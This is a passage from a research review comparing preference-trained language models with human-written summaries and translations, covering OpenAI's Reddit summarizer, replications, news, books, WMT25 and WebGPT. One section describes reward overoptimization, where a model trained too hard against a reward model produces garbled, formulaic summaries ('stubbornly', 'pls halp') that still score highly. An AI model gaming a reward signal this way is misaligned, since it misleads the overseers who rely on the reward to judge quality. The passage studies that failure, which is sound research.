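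The paper also reports ROUGE scores, which do not depend on the raters. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with the reference text. On both kinds of text, the model trained only on preferences scored below the imitation-trained model that raters had clearly rejected, and the model trained both ways scored highest of the three. ROUGE is a poor measure here because it rewards only resemblance to the human summary, so it could never show that a model had surpassed that summary. The researchers were uneasy about reporting their own ratings and did so only for the accuracy counts. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

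"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" blames its mixed results on the quality of the data and proposes collecting it in larger, slower batches, which would leave time to check it. It also suggests asking raters to describe or correct what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing between two summaries. When one summary omits something and the other gets a detail wrong, careful raters will disagree about which fault is worse, but they may still agree that both are faults.

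## The 2020 Reddit summaries preferred to the authors' own

In 2020, much of the same OpenAI group tried again, with larger models, slower data collection and raters they trained themselves. Raters again preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own, and this time copying doesn't explain the preference. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their models significantly outperform the human reference summaries. That is true of the summaries they used, which the posters had written for other Reddit users.

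### The posts and the raters

The team started from about three million posts that included the poster's own summary. They removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They then kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, and set aside about 5% of these for testing. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The length filter probably improved the human summaries, because those under 16 tokens were usually poor and the team's reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average.

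To avoid repeating the problems of 2019, the researchers first made many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They then wrote the instructions, which listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and style.

According to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave them less reason to hurry. New raters received paid training that included the researchers' choices and reasons for some pairs of summaries. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

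The raters made 64,832 comparisons. About 28,000 of them included the poster's own summary, so the reward model learned directly what raters liked and disliked about the human texts. To check whether raters' standards shifted over the months, the researchers had them compare an imitation-trained model's summaries with the posters' in most batches. That model's win rate stayed roughly constant.

### How far the raters agreed

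Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on the same comparisons. The margins of error overlap, and the team had selected and coached the raters to agree with the researchers, so the higher figure doesn't mean that raters judged better. In the evaluations behind the main results, raters agreed with researchers and with one another 73% of the time.

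In the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. If each rater independently picked the better summary with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be about 83%. Taking the majority choice of three raters should then raise agreement with a researcher from 72% to about 78%, and the team measured 77%.

The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is wrong, though. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from this dataset that 22 raters judged. The raters split 11 to 11 on a pair about a road trip across the United States, and all 22 chose the same summary in a pair about dating a married man. If each rater were right 83% of the time on every pair, 22 raters would split evenly on only about three pairs in 10,000. The 72% average therefore covers some pairs with a clear winner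 and others with none.

When researchers discussed a pair before choosing, their agreement rose to about 95%, so some disagreements must have come from details one person had overlooked, although discussion also makes people conform. Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier research in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not match those of experts. The 2020 raters had far more training than typical crowd workers, but they were trained to the researchers' own standard, which the team did not check against professional editors.

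### The results

Each model summarized posts that it had not seen in training, and raters compared its summary with the one the poster had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for the smaller preference-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and 70% of the time for the larger one, with 6.7 billion. The figure was 43% for an imitation-trained model about ten times the size of the smaller preference-trained model.

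The 43% fits what one would expect from imitation, since a model that learns to write like the posters should write roughly as well as they do. After preference training, a much smaller model wrote summaries that were preferred to the posters' own, without the copying seen in 2019. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also occurred in the post, in the same order. This share was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model and 49% for the imitation-trained model of the same size.

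Raters also scored summaries separately from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The instructions reserved high overall scores for summaries that were hard to improve, and capped accuracy at 5 for any summary that included even a small statement not in the post. The larger preference-trained model's summaries received a 7 overall 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' own summaries and 20% for those of the imitation-trained model of the same size. Its advantage over the imitation-trained models was largest on coverage.

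A win rate doesn't show whether raters thought either text was good, since they could have given both low marks. In these scores, raters found nothing important to improve in nearly half of the model's summaries and in under a quarter of the posters'.

### Correcting for length

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the preference-trained models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To separate length from other differences, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. It amounts to

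P(A preferred to B) = σ( s_A − s_B + λ log(length of A / length of B) )

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the sources that wrote the two summaries, λ measures how much length helps, and σ is the sigmoid function from the reward model's formula. All the strengths and λ come from the data. When the two lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero, and σ(s_A − s_B) estimates how often raters would choose A over a B of the same length.

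Correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate against the posters' summaries from 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, its lead fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length explains about a quarter of that lead. Length also explains about a third of the gap between this model and the imitation-trained model of the same size. In a separate check, the model beat the posters' summaries at every summary length.

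The formula assumes that extra length helps every writer equally. It also removes the benefit of length, although a longer summary can cover more of the post, and raters were supposed to value coverage. The 70% figure is fairer for a reader who wants the most information in 48 tokens, and the 65% figure is fairer for one who wants the best summary of a given length. Neither figure shows how the posters would have done if they had known they had 48 tokens and were competing for a rater's approval.

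### The date at the beach

The paper's main example is a post by a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his first date. He says he had a girlfriend for three years but "no actual dating happened". He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they plan to cycle half an hour to the beach the next day. He asks for tips on what to bring and do.

His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified," followed by questions about what to bring and what to do. The imitation-trained model's summary begins "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and includes the same questions. The preference-trained model's summary begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach," followed by a request for tips, a mention that he is a bit nervous and excited, and "Thanks!"

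Someone who read only the poster's summary would probably think that he had just left a long relationship, or that he was finally taking his girlfriend out. Reddit users could read the post above it, so they would not be misled. The model's summary makes sense on its own and includes the two facts that matter most for advice, that this is his first date and that it is tomorrow. It leaves out the girl and how they met, and uses words to thank the reader. The summary from the imitation-trained model is also accurate, but it does not mention that he has never been on a date.

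The researchers picked this post because it is short. Results are more mixed for three other posts that they published with raters' scores. On a post about a missed work schedule, the poster's summary scored 6 overall and the summaries from both preference-trained models scored 5. On one about an uncertain new relationship, both models' summaries scored 7. The poster's scored 6, and it claimed that feelings were "obviously mutual" although the post expresses doubt about that. On a complaint about a boyfriend's video gaming, all three summaries scored 7.

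### Could the raters have written better summaries?

The posters lost partly because they were writing for other purposes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models have "likely not reached human-level performance" because the reference summaries were not the best possible. In the experiments on how strongly to optimize against the reward model, the best samples scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the posters' summaries, so by that measure a few posters had written summaries as good as the model's.

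Having the raters write summaries themselves would have been a better test of human writing, since they knew the criteria. Stiennon and colleagues did not do this, but they came close in a test of the reward model, when they asked raters to make small edits to improve summaries written by posters or by imitation-trained models. Other raters, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84% of the time. An appendix gives 85.6%, with longer edits preferred 89% of the time and shorter ones 76%.

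The raters could therefore reliably improve on the kind of text that the model had beaten. If the 84% and the model's 70% came from comparisons with the same texts, the sigmoid formula would predict that the edited summaries would beat the model's about 69% of the time. This estimate is rough because posters did not write many of the summaries that were edited, and a correction to a text is easier to notice than a difference between two unrelated texts.

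Raters evidently thought that many of the preference-trained model's summaries could be better, since they gave 55% of them less than full marks. Nobody edited the summaries, so the project didn't test whether the raters could have improved them or whether other raters would have agreed that the changes were improvements.

### Comparisons against better demonstrations

The model with the 43% win rate was trained to imitate more than 100,000 summaries that posters had written quickly and for free. The model with the 61% win rate began with the same summaries, then learned from comparisons that paid, supervised raters spent thousands of hours making. Its advantage could come from comparisons being a better way to train a model, or from the raters taking more care than the posters.

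A fair test would have had raters spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, and then trained a model to imitate those. Stiennon and colleagues say this was too expensive. They still expect comparisons to work better for tasks where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time, which is plausible, but their data cannot show it. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which studies the trade-off between the two kinds of training, doesn't provide this test for summaries either, because it uses the posters' summaries as demonstrations and the language model GPT-4o as the judge. Teams that hired people to write replies for assistants came closer to a fair test.

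### The same model on news articles

The researchers had their Reddit models summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles without training them further, and raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The raters also scored the highlights that the news sites had published and summaries from several other models, including T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained to imitate the highlights.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
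|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, imitating the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| Published highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI 6.7B model, imitating the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| OpenAI 6.7B model, preference-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| OpenAI 6.7B model, imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The preference-trained model's summaries were rated nearly as high as the highlights, though they were little more than half as long. OpenAI says its summaries rated higher once length was taken into account, but that result depends on the length chosen. Based on the paper's estimates of how much each source gains from extra length, the highlights would score about 5.35 at the model's average of 175 characters, slightly above the model. The two would score the same at about 188 characters, and the model would be far ahead at 314, the highlights' average.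 This larger lead is an extrapolation, because the model's summaries were seldom close to that long.

The highlights were also a weak baseline, since some left out key points or added facts that weren't in the article. One article reported that a Dutch firm had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. Its published highlights said the robots were made of old car parts and named the artist who built them, but mentioned neither the firm nor the event. These highlights scored 3, and the article's first three sentences scored 7.

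T5 beat the highlights at the same average length, although it had learned only by imitating them. One likely reason is that it stayed close to the article. Its summaries shared 69% of their word pairs with the article, compared with 37% for the highlights. Facts missing from an article are hard to predict from it, so a model that writes the most probable summary tends to leave them out. However, beating these highlights is little evidence that T5 could beat a careful human writer.

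### Pushing the reward model too far

To produce overoptimization, the researchers weakened the penalty for drift and trained against an earlier version of their reward model. Raters then compared the results with the posters' summaries. The model's win rate rose at first and then fell, until higher rewards went with worse summaries.

The worst samples came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from the imitation-trained original, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. Nearly all of them say that somebody "stubbornly" does something, often despite a reasonable compromise offer, then add a run of question marks and end by begging for help, often with "pls halp". In a summary about a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the model wrote that he stubbornly "postponees" his hobby for logistical reasons, and it swore about his "policy". The summaries are still somewhat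 related to the posts, which may be why the reward model kept scoring them highly.

The team found smaller faults in the reward models by testing them on summaries altered by hand. Both sizes of model scored the original above a version with people's roles swapped more than 90% of the time, so their scores did depend on content. But both were biased toward longer summaries. When raters had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the shorter version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

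Another test added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about 66% of the time. Most posts in the training data ask for advice, so the model had probably learned that good summaries end with a question. The larger reward model avoided this error about three times out of four. However, it preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

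The researchers also selected summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap score that the 2019 team had reported. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models, so overoptimization also occurs with metrics that aren't trained on human choices.

### Other teams, other judges

Researchers have reused the Reddit posts and OpenAI's comparisons many times, which makes it possible to see how much the result depends on one team's models and raters. Most of these researchers used a language model instead of human raters for the final evaluation.

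| Test | Source of the comparisons used for training | Judge of the final comparison | Win rate over the posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7B model | Hired raters | Hired raters | 70%, or 65% at equal length |
| *Direct Preference Optimization*, direct method | The same raters | GPT-4 | 61% |
| *Direct Preference Optimization*, PPO | The same raters | GPT-4 | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues, 6.9B model | The same raters | GPT-3.5 | Nearly 80% |
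| Lee and colleagues, human feedback | The same raters | Human evaluators | 80% |
| Lee and colleagues, AI feedback | A language model | Human evaluators | 79% |

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, which trains a model directly on the comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, and the model also beat one trained with PPO. Volunteers judged some of the summaries too, but only in comparisons between models. In those, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. However, it rated the imitation-trained model much lower than people did. That model won 32% of its comparisons with the PPO model according to GPT-4 and 43% according to people. GPT-4 had also preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers rewrote its instructions to stress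 conciseness. The 61% therefore measures GPT-4's preferences under one set of instructions.

The same models, tested on news articles without further training, had a win rate of only 36% against the published highlights. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on conciseness, so the result is hard to compare with the ratings of OpenAI's contractors.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 procedure with openly available models of three sizes. Larger models did better, as in the original. The win rate also rose with summary length. The preference-trained models beat the imitation-trained ones at every length, but the researchers could not tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5, which judged them, was biased toward length.

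Two of their smallest models were again overoptimized, this time running words together without spaces. They received high rewards but won less than 20% of comparisons against the posters' own summaries. One published sample contains a subtler failure. A poster describes how his mother woke him with a loud television and he took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat with enough bass to shake the walls. A small preference-trained model wrote that the mother's noise shook the walls. The largest reward model gave this summary 1.33 and the poster's accurate one 1.34.

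Huang and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained model would have chosen each token that the fine-tuned models chose. It usually would have, and most of the differences were at the start and end of a summary. They suggest that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining, which fits the larger models' advantage. The check exaggerates this somewhat, because a few changed words at the start can determine what the pretrained model would write next.

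The clearest support for the 2020 result comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), because people judged the final summaries. The Google researchers trained one model on OpenAI's human comparisons and another on choices made by a larger language model, PaLM 2. Evaluators preferred the first model's summaries to the posters' own 80% of the time and the second model's 79% of the time, with no significant preference between the two models. For this task, replacing the raters' choices with a language model's made almost no difference to evaluators' preferences. Both models wrote longer summaries than the imitation-trained model. They were still preferred to it after a correction for length, but the 80% and 79% figures are uncorrected.

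Some of the increase from 70% to 80% probably came from a better starting model. The model trained on human comparisons won 73% of the time against the imitation-trained one. Combining this with the 80% in the sigmoid formula gives an estimate that imitation alone would have beaten the posters about 60% of the time, compared with 43% for the much larger imitation-trained model of 2020. If this estimate is right, pretraining had improved enough for a small model to surpass the posters by imitating them.

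The posters' summaries are still a standard baseline. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains a small model on the Reddit posts and reports how often GPT-4 prefers its summaries to the posters'. This win rate is useful for ranking training methods, but it compares them with a fixed set of casual summaries that a better writer could have improved.

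## Tests against better reference texts in news, books and translation

Reddit posters wrote their summaries quickly and for free. If that explains most of the model's 70% win rate, its lead should shrink or vanish when researchers select, instruct and pay the human writers. Such tests exist for news articles, whole books and translations.

### Published news summaries as a model to imitate

The summaries that news sites publish are a poor standard, as the Reddit team found when it tested its models on CNN and Daily Mail articles. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) examined whether models should still learn from them. It compared three models on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Two, BRIO and T0, had learned to summarize from large collections of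 published news summaries. The third was a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from OpenAI's InstructGPT series. As far as the researchers knew, it had not trained on those collections, and it received only an instruction to summarize each article, in three sentences for CNN and one for the BBC.

For each article, three people living in the news outlet's country picked the summary they would most like to see while browsing the web. A majority chose GPT-3's summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. The runners-up were BRIO at 36% on CNN and T0 at 30% on the BBC. All three raters chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles. Some of GPT-3's lead may come from length, since its summaries of CNN articles averaged roughly 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0.

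The test included no human-written summaries, so it gives no win rate against people, but it shows that imitating published summaries held the other two models back. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE ranked the models in the opposite order and scored GPT-3 below a summary made of an article's first three sentences.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the published BBC summaries as accurate only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for summaries by the same GPT-3 model, which the paper calls Instruct Davinci. Each BBC "summary" in this collection is the article's own opening, which the collection's creators removed from the text, so it can contain facts that the rest of the article never repeats. When the researchers showed Instruct Davinci five of these summaries as examples, its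 accuracy on BBC articles fell from 97% to 77%.

In the same ratings, an instruction-trained model with 350 million parameters scored higher on CNN and Daily Mail articles than plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. But plain GPT-3 improved greatly after seeing five examples. Its relevance score rose from 3.50 to 4.34 out of 5, close to Instruct Davinci's 4.60. This suggests that pretraining gave the large model most of its ability to summarize, and that further training made it use that ability on request. OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained the Instruct models, so Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues could only name learning from human choices as one possible cause of their better scores.

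### Freelance writers on the same articles

To get a fairer human standard, the researchers hired six freelancers on Upwork who had written blog posts, product descriptions and similar texts, choosing them after a trial in which candidates summarized five articles. Three of the writers summarized each of 100 articles. Each summary took about 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4. The instructions asked for around 50 words, in the style of a newsletter that keeps readers up to date.

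Instruct Davinci tended to overshoot word limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get about 50. In the pairs that raters compared, the writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0, so length gave neither side an advantage.

Crowdworkers scored a sample of the freelancers' summaries in the same way as the earlier ones:

| Source of the summary | Marked accurate | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Relevance, 1 to 5 |
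|---|---|---|---|
| Published with the articles | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

When the freelancers' summaries replaced the published ones, the model lost nearly all of its lead on relevance, and the freelancers scored higher on coherence. Six raters then compared 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary, and could call a pair equal. Overall, they liked the freelancers' and the model's summaries equally.

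The raters hardly agreed with one another, however. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.07. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to two raters choosing the same summary about 53% or 54% of the time, compared with 73% in the evaluations of the Reddit summaries. Each rater leaned consistently towards either the model or the writers, and these leanings cancelled out in the average. The win rate of 50% therefore came at least partly from raters who saw a clear difference but had opposite tastes.

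One article was about a Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. The published summary opened with "Rare tote is so exclusive" and did not name the brand until its last word. Instruct Davinci's summary began "The article discusses a pink Hermes Birkin bag", then mentioned the rubies on it and its value as an investment. The freelancer's summary opened with the brand's history and ended with the celebrities and royalty who own its bags. Most readers would rank the published summary last, but the choice between the other two is a matter of taste.

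The writers also copied less than the model. About 92% of the words in the model's summaries appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the writers. The model copied an average of 12 words at a time, and the writers copied 2. In ten pairs that the researchers analyzed by hand, the writers never copied a whole sentence, although nobody had told them to paraphrase. The researchers expected paraphrasing to fit more facts into the same length, but raters found the paraphrased summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time. Raters agreed more on this question, with an alpha of 0.32.

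The 2019 raters almost always preferred copied sentences to human-written ones, but these raters did not when they compared the model's summaries with summaries of equal length by competent writers. Copying still seems to have helped accuracy, since the model's summaries were rated slightly more accurate than the writers'.

One of the six raters, who had also written some of the summaries, paraphrased heavily when writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues see a gap between how people write and what they choose, and suggest that training on people's choices might exploit it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is very thin. With only 100 pairs, a rater with no real preference could choose the model's summaries 57% of the time by chance.

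The freelancers were not journalists and spent at most 15 minutes on each article, so the test shows parity with competent paid writers but not with the best ones.

### A researcher's ranking of the Reddit summaries

Reddit posters' own summaries, which had lost to those of OpenAI's summarizer, did better against a larger model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on 100 Reddit posts. Its summaries won 35.0% of comparisons with the posters' own (standard error 4.8 points), while plain GPT-3's won 19.0%.

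The researchers wanted to teach a model with written criticism instead of choices, much as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed after their raters rewarded copying. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on 100 of InstructGPT's summaries. InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program picked the revision whose meaning was closest to the feedback. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the 100 chosen revisions.

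In one published example, a woman suspects that her boyfriend lied about visiting an old flame. InstructGPT's first summary covered only whether she should raise it with him. According to the feedback, the visit would have come early in the relationship, he had already denied it when they were both drunk, and he had lied before. The chosen revision included all of this. Her own summary mentioned only that she had once asked him about meeting a girl, suspected that he had lied and wondered whether to bring it up.

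The finished model won 51.0% of comparisons with the posters' own summaries, with a standard error of 5.0 points. A model trained to imitate InstructGPT's unrevised summaries won 44.0%, so training on such summaries improved GPT-3 even without the feedback. The feedback model beat this second model in 57.0% of direct comparisons. These figures are imprecise because the test used only 100 posts. The 51% is consistent with a true win rate of about 41% to 61%, and the 57% is only modest evidence that the feedback helped.

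InstructGPT's 35% is far below the 70% that OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer reached against summaries from the same collection. The smaller model was trained on about 65,000 comparisons of this kind of summary, while InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in general. One researcher alone ranked InstructGPT's summaries and may have had different standards from OpenAI's contractors. Some of the published revisions also refer to "the author" or "the original poster", which few posters would do, so the judge could sometimes have guessed which summaries came from a model. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every win to weak references, because a large preference-trained model lost to these same casual texts without being trained for the task.

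### Whole books

A person needs many hours of reading to write or check a summary of a whole book. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including several members of the Reddit team, published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons to summarize short passages of fiction, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Raters could judge a single step quickly without reading the entire book.

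People who had read the book scored the finished summaries from 1 to 7. The model's summaries scored a 6, similar to the average human-written summary, for about 5% of the books, and a 5 for about 15%.

People who had read each book wrote the human summaries for the evaluation. On most books the model's summaries were worse, although preference training on short passages had worked well. One likely reason is that each step uses only what the previous step kept, so a detail that matters only at the end of a novel can be lost early. Current models can process a whole book at once, so the 5% reflects the 2021 method rather than the limit of today's systems.

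### Professional translations

Haoran Xu and colleagues questioned the quality of professional human reference translations in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper. They used automatic tools that score a translation against its source text, and found that a good translation model's output often scored higher than the human reference. Their training method therefore scores the reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by their own model. It treats the highest-scoring as the preferred text and the lowest-scoring, which is sometimes the human reference, as the rejected one.

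This evidence depends on the scoring tools, which can mislead. In the 2025 round of the annual evaluation held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), automatic tools ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. The human annotators placed it in the top group for only three. Its developers had used similar tools as the reward in training, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may explain the gap. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the system that the tools ranked first received 3.2 points out of 100 from people. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that such tools tend to miss.

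The human evaluation is more reliable evidence about the references. Translation agencies produced the human translations, and the organizers chose the source texts for their difficulty. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. For Korean and for Japanese to Chinese, the score is a penalty computed from the marked errors, so scores closer to zero are better.

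| Translation | Human reference | Best system | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected bilingual crowdworkers |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional translators |
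| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professional translators |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected bilingual crowdworkers |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected bilingual crowdworkers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected bilingual crowdworkers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
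| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected bilingual crowdworkers |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected bilingual crowdworkers |

The human reference was in the top group for the first six of these 15 pairs. It was alone there for five of them, and on Korean two systems tied with it statistically. At least one system beat it on each of the other nine pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The 2025 results are the latest, as the next WMT conference is scheduled for 28 and 29 October 2026 (WMT, 2026).

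The human reference came first in five of the six pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by other annotators (last column of the table). The organizers do not discuss this pattern. Trained translators may value choices that other bilingual readers overlook or even penalize. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowdworkers tend to rank human translations lower when they diverge from a reference text and to favor literal machine translations. But the kind of annotator also varied with the language. Icelandic and Estonian have comparatively little text for models to learn from, which could explain the human references' lead there without any difference between annotators. This explanation fits the Japanese and Korean results less well.

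Some of the references were also weak. A different sponsor paid for each language pair, so different agencies translated the texts, and Kocmi and colleagues note that these translations may not have been revised as carefully as published or legally certified ones. Two language models gave the Russian reference the lowest scores of the human references, and the human annotators agreed that it was poor. But language model scores are not a reliable way to find bad references, because the models also gave low scores to the Icelandic one, which the professional translators scored ten points above the best system.

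A translation researcher rechecked the Serbian results and found that the official annotators had missed obvious errors and marked correct passages as wrong. The researcher re-marked 40 documents and gave credit for exceptionally idiomatic passages, which the official method ignores. Such passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most at 5.7%. Gemini's translation still had clearly fewer errors than the human one. The human translation, sixth in the official ranking, was now about level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT.

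Scoring translations by counting errors may hide other strengths of human translators. Literary texts got the highest scores in the 2025 evaluation, which the organizers suggest is partly because a translation can be free of technical errors without capturing the author's voice. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, which covers a contest in translating scientific texts from English to Turkish, reports that models also still fall well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

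Most of these systems are general-purpose language models, and developers train them with different mixtures of pretraining, imitation, preference training and automatic scores. The translation results therefore show how much the models have improved overall, but not how much of that improvement is due to preference training.

### Summaries that claim too much

Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error when they read GPT-3's news summaries, and crowdworkers marked 98% of Instruct Davinci's summaries as accurate. However, news articles are easy to check, and a summary that copies long passages has few chances to introduce errors.

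Scientific papers leave more room for subtle errors. In a 2025 article on generalization bias in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for claims that had become broader than the original, such as a result about the people in a study restated as a result about people in general, or a treatment that "was" effective described as one that "is" effective. Most of the models broadened claims even when the request stressed accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written summaries of the same kind of research. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

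Overgeneralizing is an error that raters could easily miss. The broader sentence is shorter, more confident and more useful to a reader who has not seen the paper, and it usually contains nothing that sounds wrong. A rater who compares two summaries without checking the original's tense and sample would have reason to prefer it. But Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask which summaries readers preferred, so their result does not show that raters reward overgeneralizing. The models they tested all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may overgeneralize at different rates.

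### How much the references explain

Nearly all of the model's measured lead in news came from weak references. Instruct Davinci far outscored the published summaries but only tied with freelancers who wrote at the same length. Model-written book summaries from 2021 were worse than careful human ones for most books. The size of the win over Reddit posters depended heavily on whether developers had trained the model for that task.

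Translation is the exception, because the references came from paid professionals and a system still beat them in nine of 15 language pairs. Less expert annotators and uneven quality among translation agencies may explain some of the references' losses, but probably not their six-point deficit in English to Chinese, where the annotators were translators and linguists. By 2025, some models could outscore a typical commissioned translation, but the results don't show that they could outscore a careful translation revised by an editor.

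## WebGPT against its own human demonstrators

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that researches questions on the web and cites its sources. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues compared its answers with those of the paid contractors who also wrote its demonstrations, so a win would mean that the model had outperformed the people it learned from. The contractors did the same task with the same tools and under nearly the same written criteria.

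### One browser for people and model

Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. WebGPT uses a text-based browser. At each step it receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, then issues one command. It can search Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, scroll, go back or quote a passage.

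The quote command works only if the passage occurs on the page, so the model cannot invent a quotation. The browser stores each passage with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing or uses up its 100 actions, it receives the question and its stored passages and writes a roughly paragraph-length answer with numbered citations. To keep the model from copying someone else's reply, the browser hides links to Reddit and Quora and blocks pages that share ten consecutive words with the question or the Reddit answer.

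The contractors used a graphical version of this browser that gave them the same information and commands. They could remember what they had read, while the model had only its summary.

### The contractors and their criteria

OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, and paid them by the hour. Five of them supplied about half of the data. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the 6,209 demonstrations took roughly 1,550 hours and the 21,548 comparisons roughly 3,600.

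Under the full procedure, raters read each answer with its quoted passages, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the passages supported each claim, and then chose the more useful answer or called the two equal. The instructions listed unsupported claims as the first thing to weigh, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. For most of the project this procedure was compulsory only 10% of the time, and training used only the final choice. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, about the same as in the Reddit summary project.

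Nakano and colleagues consider this a fair contest because the instructions for writing and for judging stressed very similar qualities. The model and the demonstrators also both cited sources and wrote in a similar style, which made it hard for raters to guess which answer came from a person. An important difference is that a demonstrator researched and answered each question once, while the best model did so 64 times.

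### Selection beat the demonstrators by a little

The researchers trained the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, by imitation and then used best-of-64 selection, with the model browsing afresh for each attempt. Raters preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time.

They preferred the same answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues do not report how that imitation-trained model did against the demonstrators, but the two figures allow an estimate. Converting each win rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), puts them on the scale of the reward model's scores:

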